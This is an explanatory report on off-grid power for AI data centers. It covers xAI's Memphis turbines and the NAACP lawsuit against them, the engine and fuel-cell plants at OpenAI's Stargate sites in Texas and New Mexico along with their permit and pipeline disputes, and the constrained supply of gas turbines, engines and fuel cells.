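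On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. Four days later, the government filed a new claim asking her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

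On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that the turbines were exempt, but held that this view didn't bind the court (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She wrote that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She also found that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the citizen-suit law was constitutional.

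The ruling rejects xAI's main reason for not having a permit, but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. This leaves the company in a much weaker position than an ordinary procedural defeat would. The October 19 order had already allowed the government to take part in the case, which was much of what its appeal was about. The government's new claim raises the larger question of whether it can end the case, and it could appeal again if it loses.

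A fine alone probably wouldn't have deterred xAI. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the judge counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for a full year, the total would be:

27 × 365 days × $124,426 ≈ $1.23 billion

Anthropic's payments cover that in a month. An injunction is a far more serious threat, because xAI has told the court that its data centers can't currently run without the turbines.

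### Swings in demand and the need for batteries

Training a large AI model strains a small power plant because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. The site's demand can fall and rise again within a fraction of a second, faster than a turbine can adjust its fuel supply. When demand drops, the extra energy speeds up the turbine's rotor, which raises the frequency of the electricity.

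How quickly this happens depends on how much energy the spinning machines store. Suppose a site has 200 MW of turbines whose rotors hold enough energy to supply full power for two seconds, and demand suddenly falls by 50 MW. American equipment runs at 60 hertz (Hz), so the frequency initially rises by:

60 Hz × 50 MW ÷ (2 × 2 seconds × 200 MW) = 3.75 Hz per second

Generators commonly disconnect at around 62 Hz to prevent damage, so the operator would have about half a second to correct the imbalance. On a network with 200 GW of similar generators, the frequency would rise only a thousandth as fast and nobody would notice. A site that runs on its own turbines has to absorb the whole swing. Even if the turbines stay connected, the repeated changes in load wear them out.

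Musk described this problem at Colossus 1 when xAI launched its Grok 3 model in February 2025. The generators couldn't keep up with the chips' changing demand for power, so xAI added Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of a shipping container, and reprogrammed them to smooth out the swings. A battery can switch between charging and discharging in milliseconds. It absorbs the surplus when the chips pause and returns it when they start again, which keeps the load on the turbines nearly steady.

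Smoothing these power swings takes very little stored energy. A 50 MW swing that lasts one second involves about 14 kilowatt-hours, less than an electric car's battery holds. But the batteries have to deliver a lot of power at once, so xAI needed many of them. They also help when a turbine fails, by supplying power while the others increase their output.

Cleanview counts 119 Megapacks at Colossus 1 and puts their capacity at about 120 MW. Its figures for an earlier installation there imply nearly twice as much power per battery, so the actual capacity could be closer to 230 MW. xAI spent $697 million on Megapacks over two years, according to The Next Web. That is about 2% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2 alone, so batteries add little to the cost of running a site without the grid.

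### What xAI still needed from others

Colossus 2 needs about 1,140 to 1,320 MW in total to support 946 MW of IT power, assuming a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The 1,300 MW of turbines that Cleanview estimated in May would have left little or no spare capacity, which probably explains why xAI kept adding more. It could add them only while rental companies and other owners had turbines available. xAI has also ordered five large new turbines, totaling 1.9 GW, from the Korean manufacturer Doosan, but such turbines can take years to arrive.

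The turbines would also need at least 270,000 MMBtu of gas a day to run Colossus 2 at full power, assuming they burn 10 MMBtu per megawatt-hour. That is more than Energy Transfer has agreed to carry for Entergy's new plants in Louisiana. The owner of the pipeline could shut down Colossus 2 faster than a court could by cutting off the gas. Cleanview describes the site's only gas supply as a small domestic line, but a small line couldn't supply a gigawatt, so either the line is much larger than that suggests or the turbines have another source.

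Water is less of a constraint. Colossus 2 uses air-cooled chillers and dry coolers, which use fans to release heat and lose little water to evaporation. xAI still needs a local supply to fill and maintain the system. In Memphis that comes from MLGW, the utility that would also have to approve a grid connection.

xAI also depended on officials who were willing to let it continue. Mississippi's regulator exempted the turbines, extended the deadline for some of them and declined to take enforcement action. The Justice Department, EPA and the Defense Department then all helped xAI in court. With that much support, a private lawsuit still put the site's entire power supply at risk. A regulator that opposed the project could have ordered the turbines off in the first weeks, before there were any customers to complain.

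The next stage will depend even more on approvals. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW of IT power in early 2027, which would require 1,840 to 2,140 MW for the whole facility. xAI must remove its temporary turbines by July 2027, and its permit for permanent ones covers only about 1,240 MW. Batteries can't make up the difference because they only store power. xAI will need another air permit, a grid connection or more time from the state to run the temporary turbines. In May 2025 MLGW was studying options for supplying Colossus 2 with 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but a year later the site still had no power from the grid.

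## OpenAI's Stargate sites in Texas and New Mexico: running without the grid

xAI treated its trailer-mounted turbines as a stopgap. OpenAI's partners are attempting something more permanent at two of their newer sites, which will generate all their own electricity and have no grid connection. The one in Texas was about to start running in September 2026. The one in New Mexico had buildings but no power in November.

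Both sites belong to Stargate, a program by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build 10 GW of computing capacity. An older Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, has a grid connection.

| | Abilene, Texas | Shackelford County, Texas | Project Jupiter, New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Crusoe, with Lancium | Vantage Data Centers | Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets |
| Start | Construction from June 2024 | Announced August 2025 | Construction from September or October 2025 |
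| Planned IT power | Over 800 MW, already running | 1.4 GW | 1.3 to 1.75 GW |
| On-site generation | About 360 MW of gas turbines | About 2.3 GW of gas engines | Up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells |
| Grid connection | Yes | No | No |
| Latest status | 824 MW of IT power in November 2026 | About to start in September 2026 | No power in November 2026 |

At Abilene, the whole facility needs roughly 990 to 1,150 MW to support 824 MW of IT power, and the turbines can cover about a third of that total. Oracle's first racks of chips arrived in mid-2025, and Pandey and colleagues counted the site as grid-powered that December, so the turbines can't have been its main supply for more than about half a year.

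Shackelford County is just northeast of Abilene, so timing probably explains the difference between the two sites. According to Pandey and colleagues, the large data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023. By late 2025, developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, but ERCOT had approved barely more than one gigawatt in a year, less than a single campus of Shackelford's size would have needed.

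### How 1.4 GW of computing needs 2.3 GW of engines

In October 2025 OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant in Texas, the largest order for on-site gas generation up to that time. Holbrook and colleagues describe the Shackelford plant as more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each. About 541 of them would make 2.3 GW:

541 × 4.25 MW ≈ 2,300 MW

Cooling and electrical losses account for part of the gap between 1.4 GW and 2.3 GW, and spare engines account for the rest. The split depends on the site's peak power usage effectiveness (PUE).

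| Peak PUE | Power for the whole facility | Engines needed at full output | Spare engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,680 MW | 396 | 145 |
| 1.3 | 1,820 MW | 429 | 112 |
| 1.4 | 1,960 MW | 462 | 79 |

With a PUE of 1.3, cooling and losses add 420 MW and the spares add 480 MW.

The plant needs so many spares partly because engines need a lot of maintenance. Pandey and colleagues give an example in which an engine needs a minor service every 2,000 running hours. At that rate, 541 engines running constantly would need about 2,370 services a year, or six or seven a day. Jenbacher engines can also need major work after 60,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of typical use. Engines that started within a few months of each other would need this work at about the same time unless the operator staggers it.

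The site has enough spare engines to cover independent failures. If 5% of the engines are out of service at any time, that is 27 on average, and with independent failures the number will rarely exceed about 45. Even at a PUE of 1.4, there are 79 spares. But engines on one site share gas lines, controls and switchgear, so they can fail together. If the gas pressure drops, even 100 spare engines won't help.

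An operator can keep cold spares, which are switched off, or hot spares, which are running and can take over at once. At a PUE of 1.3, Shackelford could run every engine at 79% of its rating, so losing one would add little load to the others. This suits piston engines, which are more efficient than turbines at 50–80% of full output. Turbines also have low-emission burners that generally work properly only above about half of rated power. Below that, pollution rises sharply, and the operator may violate its air permit.

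Small engines also reduce the spare capacity the site needs. To supply 1,820 MW with 400 MW turbines, the site would need five running, a sixth in case one failed and a seventh to cover maintenance. Those seven would total 2,800 MW, 54% more than the load, compared with 26% more for the engines.

Off-grid plants still tend to be less reliable than the grid. American grid power has averaged 99.93% availability over ten years, or about six hours a year without power. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects planned for 99% or 99.9% availability, or about 88 or 9 hours a year without power. Some of the developers intend to connect to the grid later just to improve reliability.

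### Inertia and fault current

Spare engines take time to pick up load. Until they do, inertia, the resistance of spinning machines to changes in speed, slows the fall in frequency. An off-grid plant has only the inertia of its own machines.

The size of each generator matters here too. Suppose Shackelford's engines store enough energy in their moving parts to supply full power for one second, and one of the 541 fails. The frequency initially falls by:

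60 Hz × 4.25 MW ÷ (2 × 1 second × 2,295 MW) ≈ 0.06 Hz per second

Large turbines have more inertia, perhaps four seconds' worth. But if one of six 400 MW turbines fails, the other five have to make up for much more:

60 Hz × 400 MW ÷ (2 × 4 seconds × 2,000 MW) = 1.5 Hz per second

That is about 27 times as fast, and the operator would need batteries that respond almost immediately. The engines at Shackelford can mostly make up for the loss of one engine, but the swings in demand from AI training are still a problem, as they were for xAI in Memphis.

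A site running without the grid also needs a source of fault current, the surge that flows when a cable short-circuits. Circuit breakers detect this surge and disconnect the damaged section. Engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells connect through inverters, electronics that limit the current to about 1.2 to 2 times the rating. Breakers have to ignore ordinary surges, such as a large motor starting up, and the inverters' limit leaves little difference between those surges and a dangerous fault.

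A fault on a small branch circuit would still send a large surge through its breaker, because every source on the site feeds the fault. The main circuits normally carry much of the plant's output, so a fault there may not raise the current enough to trip a breaker. If the breaker doesn't trip, the damage spreads, or the inverters shut down and the site loses power. Engineers can use relays that compare the current entering and leaving a section, or add synchronous condensers, which are large machines that spin without an engine and supply both inertia and fault current.

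This matters much more for Project Jupiter than for Shackelford, because fuel cells have no spinning parts. Their manufacturer, Bloom Energy, pairs them with supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate from industry contacts that 2.45 GW of fuel cells would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation they cite has 58 MW, so OpenAI would be depending on an almost thirtyfold scale-up that is physically possible but has never been done.

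### Getting gas to an off-grid site

An off-grid site also has to secure its own fuel. Even if it is near a pipeline, it needs a contract for firm delivery, which specifies a maximum daily quantity, a delivery point and sometimes a minimum pressure. Customers without a firm contract may lose their supply when the pipeline is full, often in cold weather, when demand for gas is high.

Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day can run about 750 MW of piston engines. At that rate, Shackelford would need about 364 million cubic feet a day for an 1,820 MW load. That is more than a third of the capacity of the branch pipeline Energy Transfer is building for Entergy's plants in Louisiana. The plant can't switch to the grid if its gas supply fails, so it needs a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas or engines that can burn another fuel.

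Building a pipeline is relatively easy in Texas. A line that stays within the state needs approval only from the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas despite its name, plus federal permits to cross some waterways. Crusoe applied on its own to build a 16-inch line to the power plant at Abilene. A developer can't force landowners to sell if the line is purely for its own use, so one refusal can mean a new route.

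A pipeline costs little compared with an AI campus. A developer at Sweetwater, Texas, budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile pipeline extension, or about $3.9 million a mile. At that price, the 18-mile line to Project Jupiter would cost roughly $69 million, about a thousandth of the $66.3 billion that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects for the campus.

### Project Jupiter's turbines and the 250-ton threshold

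Project Jupiter is in the far south of New Mexico, near Santa Teresa and the borders with Texas and Mexico. Oracle will lease it for 18 years for OpenAI to use, and Cleanview lists no public plan to connect it to the grid. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1.75 GW, which is exactly 2.45 GW divided by a PUE of 1.4 and would leave no spare fuel cells. Holbrook and colleagues estimate 1.3 GW. If Jupiter had the same ratio of generation to IT power as Shackelford, it would have about 1.5 GW of IT power, so Epoch AI's figure is probably too high.

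The developers applied for air permits on November 17, 2025. They split the power supply into two plants, called the East and West microgrids. The West plant would have had 54 turbines with a combined capacity of about 1,677 MW, and the East plant would have been larger.

At full power, the East plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx) a year. The developers asked for a legal limit of 248.9 tons, less than half that amount and just under the 250 tons that trigger major-source review. The 1.1-ton margin equals about 18 hours of emissions at full power. The plan also relied on the state treating the two plants as separate sources, because their combined emissions would have been almost twice the threshold.

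New Mexico's Environment Department objected that it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold in practice. The developers lowered both limits to 245 tons, which increased the East plant's margin from 18 hours to three and a half days. That was enough for the department to declare the applications complete and announce that it intended to issue the permits. The change seems unlikely to have made the limits much easier to enforce, because the data center needs power around the clock.

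Oracle sent the department a letter of support, arguing that plants independent of the local grid would not affect residents' bills (Pitcock, 2026, *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*). The public was less supportive and sent 7,155 comments. Two state lawmakers requested a hearing, and the state's environment secretary agreed in March 2026. This moved the deadline for a decision from April 22 to July 21, according to News From The States.

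On April 27, before the hearing, the developers withdrew both applications and announced that fuel cells would replace the turbines and diesel generators. They said the new plan would "dramatically reduce water use and protect local air quality" (quoted in Bowling, 2026, *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*). In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan*, Oracle's Robin (2026) acknowledged that residents were asking why they should believe a company that had changed its story.

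### Fuel cells, the hearing and the Supreme Court

A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so it produces very little NOx. The new design would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, 92% less than the two capped turbine plants. With emissions that low, the argument over enforceable NOx limits would no longer matter.

Fuel cells running on natural gas still release carbon dioxide, so the climate argument against the plant remains. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, reports projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, twice Albuquerque's. If the plant ran constantly at 2.45 GW, it would emit about 0.47 tons per megawatt-hour, roughly a quarter more than a modern combined-cycle plant. These emissions can't trigger major-source review on their own, but they gave opponents a reason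 to keep opposing the project.

Yucca Growth Infrastructure filed the new application, and a decision is due by November 23, 2026. The hearing officer, Max Shepherd, first scheduled a hearing for October 19. The company's lawyer, Jennifer Bradfute, wanted it sooner and warned that her client could lose $325 million a month, according to New Mexico PBS. That figure is plausible, since the site without its chips costs about $270 million to $360 million a month, based on Epoch AI's figures for building costs and about $5 billion per gigawatt for the power plant.

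In late July, Shepherd moved the hearing up to September 14. A lawyer for the opponents complained that they wouldn't have time to read thousands of pages of records and prepare expert witnesses, News From The States reported. Two environmental groups then asked for Shepherd's removal, arguing that he wasn't impartial.

New Energy Economy, a clean energy group, argued to the state Supreme Court that the hearing was premature because the gas pipeline for the fuel cells hadn't been through its own approvals, according to News From The States. The court halted the air quality permit process on Sunday night, August 23 (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). Shepherd withdrew from the case the next day. On September 1, the justices unanimously refused to let any part of the process restart.

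The court unanimously lifted the pause on September 17, after less than four weeks, and denied the challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The justices also dismissed a second case (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). The ruling let the permit and the pipeline go through their reviews at the same time. If New Energy Economy had won, each approval would have had to wait for the previous one, which could have delayed the developers by much more than a month.

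But by then the November deadline was very tight. In October, Environment Department staff noted that newer modeling had doubled some estimates of pollutant concentrations, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Higher concentrations might still meet air standards, but they gave both sides another point to dispute. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reported at the end of the month that neither the department nor the hearing officer would formally decide whether to keep to the timetable.

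In early November the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the hearing. Gentin (2026) reports in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that this was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the permit down. With the hearing still to come, a decision by November 23 was very unlikely, and none had been reported by early December.

### The late pipeline

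The developers probably changed their minds partly because a permit wouldn't yet have given them any electricity. The fuel cells need gas from the Green Chile pipeline, a 17.77-mile branch that Energy Transfer's subsidiary Transwestern wants to build. The branch would connect to an interstate pipeline, so it needs approval from FERC as well as New Mexico.

Transwestern applied on January 29, 2026, through a faster process for smaller projects (Federal Register, 2026). Approval under that process is automatic after 60 days unless somebody objects. By September the project needed a full FERC order, so it evidently had not been approved automatically.

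The contract called for gas by August 15. On August 14, Transwestern changed the date to February 1, 2027, although it had no approved route. Holbrook and colleagues think even that is too early, because Transwestern would have needed FERC's approval by about mid-November, and FERC had never approved a comparable project so quickly. They expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028.

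State officials have also been trying to slow the pipeline. In October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). FERC can approve the line over the state's objections, and its approval would let Transwestern use eminent domain. But Torrez could challenge the approval in court.

Oracle may truck in gas instead, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. Oracle already trucks gas to a site near Salt Lake City and pays about four times the pipeline price.

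Gas delivered by truck could supply Jupiter's first phase but not the full site. If the fuel cells use 7 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour and a truck carries 400 MMBtu, a first phase of 100 MW would need about 42 deliveries a day, and the full 2.45 GW would need more than 1,000. The added cost would hardly matter for the first phase. If pipeline gas costs $3 per MMBtu, trucking would add about $55 million a year, less than the cost of leaving 100 MW of finished computing capacity idle for a month. Trucking would not remove the need for an air permit, which a notice reproduced in a public comment by Blackwood describes as a permit to construct the plant, not just to run it.

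### Why Texas was faster

OpenAI has the same need for power at Shackelford and Jupiter, and Oracle is its partner at both. The two sites account for more than $150 billion of OpenAI's contracted spending with Oracle. Oracle and OpenAI ordered Shackelford's engines only a month before Jupiter's developers applied for their first permits. Shackelford was about to start eleven months after the order, but Jupiter still had neither a permit nor gas a year after those first applications.

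Pollution doesn't explain the difference. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative emission rate for plants with pollution controls. At that rate, powering an 1,820 MW load at Shackelford would emit about 1,750 tons of NOx a year. Actual emissions may be much lower, but the engines would have to be very clean to match the 37 tons planned for Jupiter.

Texas has also permitted fuel cells much faster. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant there was authorized 26 days after the application, for a $900 fee. It used a standard permit, which a developer can get by showing that its equipment meets limits the state has already set. The plant may never be built, since the permit doesn't require a tenant, financing or a gas supply. Pandey and colleagues also warn that air permits for on-site power can take a year or more, even in Texas.

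Jupiter's developers caused some of their own delay. By choosing turbines and then asking for limits just below the threshold, they lost more than five months before they refiled. The pipeline's timing is also only partly a New Mexico problem. Even if gas doesn't arrive until May 2027, the line will have taken about 15 months from the federal application, while the line serving Entergy's plants in Louisiana, a friendlier state, is planned to take 19. Texas developers avoid the federal wait because their pipelines can stay within the state.

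If Jupiter gets its permit this winter and gas in the spring, it will have its first power about 19 months after construction began, which would still be fast for a site with no grid connection. The greater danger for OpenAI is that Jupiter needs the permit, the pipeline and the power plant, and has no utility to supply it if any one of them fails.

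## The supply of turbines, engines and fuel cells

OpenAI's Shackelford County site needed 2.3 GW of INNIO's Jenbacher engines, about two-thirds of the 3.5 GW or so that INNIO had the capacity to build in 2025. If developers keep placing orders of that size, could one of them order generating equipment faster than the industry can make it?

### Types of generator

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades that spin a shaft. The largest produce about 400 MW each, and utilities usually put them in combined-cycle plants. The core of a turbine that size weighs 300 to 500 tons and has to travel by special barge, rail car or trailer.

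Smaller turbines fit on ordinary trucks. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and can go from cold to full power in five to ten minutes. Industrial turbines are simpler, run at lower temperatures and cost less to maintain, but they take about 20 minutes to start. They therefore need batteries or diesel generators beside them if they later serve as backup power.

Reciprocating engines come in two kinds. High-speed engines are small enough to fit in a container, while medium-speed engines turn about half as fast, wear more slowly and weigh much more. Fuel cells come almost entirely from Bloom Energy, which builds 1-kilowatt stacks into 325-kilowatt units.

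Most of the prices and times below come from a December 2025 market survey by Pandey and colleagues. The combined-cycle price covers Entergy's latest estimate for its Louisiana plants and a BNP Paribas analyst's figure for PJM.

| Type | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Lead time | Installation | Gas per MWh (efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle | About 400 MW per gas turbine | $2,450–3,000 | Delivery in 2031 | 24–30 months | 6.4 MMBtu (53%) |
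| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–115 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 10 MMBtu (34%) |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks | 10 MMBtu (34%) |
| High-speed engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks if truck-mounted | 8.6 MMBtu (40%) |
| Medium-speed engine | 5–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months | 8.6 MMBtu (40%) |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Up to 2 years, judging by orders | Weeks | 6–7 MMBtu (49–57%) |

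The efficiency figures divide the 3.41 MMBtu in a megawatt-hour of electricity by the energy in the gas used to generate it. Manufacturers quote over 60% for combined-cycle plants because they leave out the heat that escapes as water vapor. Lead times for small turbines are probably longer now than those listed, since Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that turbines had sold out until after 2030.

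Fuel efficiency matters less to AI developers than to utilities. A small turbine burns an extra 3.6 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour, which at $3 per MMBtu adds about $95 million a year for 1 GW running constantly. That is around 1% of the annual cost of owning and running a gigawatt-scale AI site.

Fuel cell stacks last only five or six years, so a 2.45 GW plant like Project Jupiter's would need new or refurbished stacks for about 450 MW of capacity every year. Bloom has said it can reach 2 GW of annual production by the end of 2026, and maintaining that one plant could eventually take more than a fifth of that output.

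### What the makers can build

| Maker | Recent yearly output | Announced expansion |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW, its target rate for the third quarter of 2026 | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | About 20 GW | Over 30 GW by 2028–30 |
| Mitsubishi | Probably about 10 GW | 30% more |
| Caterpillar | Small turbines: 0.6 GW on average in 2020–24 | Turbines: 2.5 times the 2024 level by 2030. Large engines: nearly 3 times the 2024 level |
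| INNIO | 3.5 GW in 2025 | About 10 GW by 2030 |
| Bloom Energy | Up to 2 GW by the end of 2026 | Further expansion under way |

GE Vernova's figures are from Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The Mitsubishi estimate is a guess. It is based on a remark by Pandey and colleagues that Mitsubishi's two larger rivals had shrunk to roughly its sales volume, and both rivals had years below 10 GW between 2017 and 2022. Bloomberg reported that Mitsubishi planned to double its capacity, but the company mentioned only the 30% increase on its earnings calls. Wärtsilä, a Finnish company that also makes ship engines, promised only incremental expansion in 2025, but by September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues counted it among the makers expanding faster than the big turbine companies.

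Orders have grown much faster than output. GE Vernova had 62 GW of gas turbines under contract or reserved in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). By September 2026 it had 122 GW, and it expected at least 130 GW by the end of December (GE Vernova, 2026). In the first three months of 2026 it signed agreements for 21 GW, slightly more than it can build in a year (GE Vernova, 2026).

If GE Vernova ships 5 GW in the last quarter of 2026, 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW in 2030, it will have delivered 106 GW of the current 122 GW total, leaving 16 GW for 2031. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the company was already taking reservations for 2031. A combined-cycle plant that gets its turbine that year would probably start running in 2033.

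Some of these customers may never build anything. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in March that customers reserving a slot often put down 20–25% of the turbine's price before hiring a construction company or finding fuel. These reservations made up 43 GW of the 83 GW total at the end of 2025. The company has little reason to turn such customers away, because the prices on their reservations were 10 to 20 percentage points higher than those of existing orders.

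Siemens Energy is in a similar position, with a backlog in the spring of about 60 GW, or three years of output, according to S&P Global. It booked orders for 179 turbines in half a year, compared with 194 in the whole previous year, according to Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s*. In August, Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported that the company's gas business was receiving orders worth 2.65 times its revenue.

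### Blades, transformers and switchgear

The gas entering a modern large turbine is hotter than the melting point of its blades. Foundries cast the hottest blades as single crystals of nickel alloy, because hot metal under stress tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals. They pour the metal around a ceramic core and then dissolve the core, which leaves channels for cooling air.

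Few companies can make these castings. Pandey and colleagues name four that dominate Western production: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. All four also supply makers of jet engines, who compete with makers of power-plant turbines for castings. The ceramics are in short supply, and the alloys contain rare metals such as rhenium and yttrium, the latter subject to Chinese export restrictions. An AI developer could pay a foundry to expand, but the foundry would still have to train specialists and secure these materials.

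Piston engines are easier to make in large numbers. They run at around 600–700°C, and most of their parts are ordinary cast iron, steel and aluminum. This probably explains why INNIO can plan to nearly triple its output by 2030 while GE Vernova plans a 50% increase.

A finished generator also needs transformers before it can power anything, and switchgear to connect it or isolate it during a fault. Data centers use much of the same medium-voltage gear inside their buildings, so a developer that builds a power plant needs more of the equipment it was already struggling to get. Holbrook and colleagues think the main equipment shortage is increasingly in transformers and switchgear rather than generators.

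Small generators make this problem worse. If every machine has its own circuit breaker, Shackelford needs 541 for its engines, while seven large turbines would need seven. The extra equipment also seems to add substantially to the cost of an off-grid plant. At $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, engines for 1 GW of IT power would cost $2.8–3.3 billion if sized in the same ratio as Shackelford's. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a whole plant at $5 billion. Batteries, electrical equipment and higher prices since 2025 presumably account for most of the difference.

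In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes high-voltage equipment such as bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal casing. The purchase gives GE Vernova more control over its supply of this equipment, but doesn't add capacity by itself.

### Why the turbine makers are cautious

GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, twice what GE Vernova hopes to make in 2030. Electricity deregulation and the dot-com boom had led American power companies to expect rapid growth in demand, and they ordered turbines in bulk. Then the bubble burst, the energy trader Enron collapsed and few orders came in for several years. Sales recovered to about 20 GW a year between 2006 and 2016 but later fell below 10 GW. Siemens went through the same two slumps.

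The blade foundries would risk even more by expanding. They are much smaller than the turbine makers, and the second slump coincided with the collapse of air travel during the pandemic. If they built new plants for an AI boom that ended in 2029, they might not survive.

The turbine makers show the same caution in how they use their cash. GE Vernova returned $5.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026, then doubled its share buyback authorization to $20 billion. Siemens Energy accelerated a €6 billion buyback. Both companies could afford another factory, but the turbine shortage lets them raise prices without the risk of building one.

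GE Vernova has become less cautious about expanding as orders have piled up. In late 2025 it planned to cap production at 24 GW a year and not enlarge its factories. Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) reports that the company was in frequent talks with the Trump administration about raising production. By July 2026 it was working toward 30 GW a year. That increase will arrive too late for a developer that wants power in 2028.

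### What buyers did when turbines sold out

Utilities compete with data centers for large turbines, but they buy far fewer piston engines. As turbines sold out, AI developers shifted their orders to engines and fuel cells. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found in February 2026 that developers were also buying refurbished turbines and truck-mounted generators.

Developers have even gone to companies with no experience in the power business. Crusoe, the builder of the Abilene site, ordered 1.2 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner and had never sold a generator. Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals for 300–500 MW with Enchanted Rock. Its generators use engines derived from truck engines and produce half a megawatt each, so each deal requires 600 to 1,000 of them.

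Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts from off-grid data centers, up from the 12 that Pandey and colleagues counted less than a year earlier. Part of the rise may come from a looser definition, because the earlier count included only suppliers with more than 400 MW each. The increase is still large, and it makes it harder for any one manufacturer to delay a developer.

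A developer can also buy someone else's place in the turbine queue. Some buyers reserved turbines without a site for them, and others had projects that failed. In the clearest public example, a delivery slot sold for 16% above the original fixed price, or 46% once all costs were included. A speculator who had paid a deposit of 20–25% of the price would have made 64–80% on that deposit, before financing and other costs.

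An AI company can afford that premium. Even if the 46% applied to the full $2,000 per kilowatt cost of an aeroderivative plant, it would add $920 million per gigawatt. A finished 1 GW data center without power wastes about that much in six weeks, and a resold slot can bring delivery forward by years. A company can therefore buy an earlier place in this queue, unlike the queue for a grid connection, but only if someone else is willing to give up a slot.

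### How much on-site generation exists

Announced generation has doubled in eight months. Cleanview counted 56 GW at 46 data centers in February 2026. *Bypassing the Grid*, an update by Thomas, Cleanview's chief executive, found about 90 GW in June, and AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) gave Cleanview's total as 97 GW in August. The October figures below come from Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

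| Amount | Compiled by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 115 GW | Cleanview, October 2026 | All on-site gas plants that developers have announced for US data centers |
| 75 GW | SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | Equipment for on-site AI power that buyers have ordered under binding contracts |
| 15.8 GW | Cleanview, October 2026 | On-site gas plants under construction |
| 4.9 GW | Cleanview, October 2026 | On-site gas plants in operation |
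| About 3 GW | SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | US computing equipment that will run on such plants by the end of 2026 |

The two smallest figures agree better than they appear to. Cleanview adds up the rated output of the generators, including spares, while SemiAnalysis counts only the IT power they support. Shackelford has 1.64 GW of generation for each gigawatt of IT power, and at that ratio:

4.9 GW ÷ 1.64 ≈ 3.0 GW

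The match is partly luck, since bridge-power sites need fewer spares and the dates differ by a few months.

The 75 GW of firm orders is harder to compare with Cleanview's totals, because a buyer can place a binding order years before construction starts. The orders should therefore exceed the 20.7 GW that is running or under construction. If both firms are tracking roughly the same projects, about 54 GW of the ordered equipment is for plants that nobody has started to build, and another 40 GW of announced plants have no firm equipment order. Given the state of the turbine market, most of the plants without orders are unlikely to open before 2030.

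Cleanview's figure of 15.8 GW under construction should also be treated with some caution. In June, Thomas put operating capacity at about 2 GW and capacity under construction at 1.1 GW, or 1.2% of the total. Thomas (2026) wrote in October, in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That would put each at about 4 GW, far below 15.8 GW. Cleanview now records the status of every generating unit, so it has probably revised its June figures upward.

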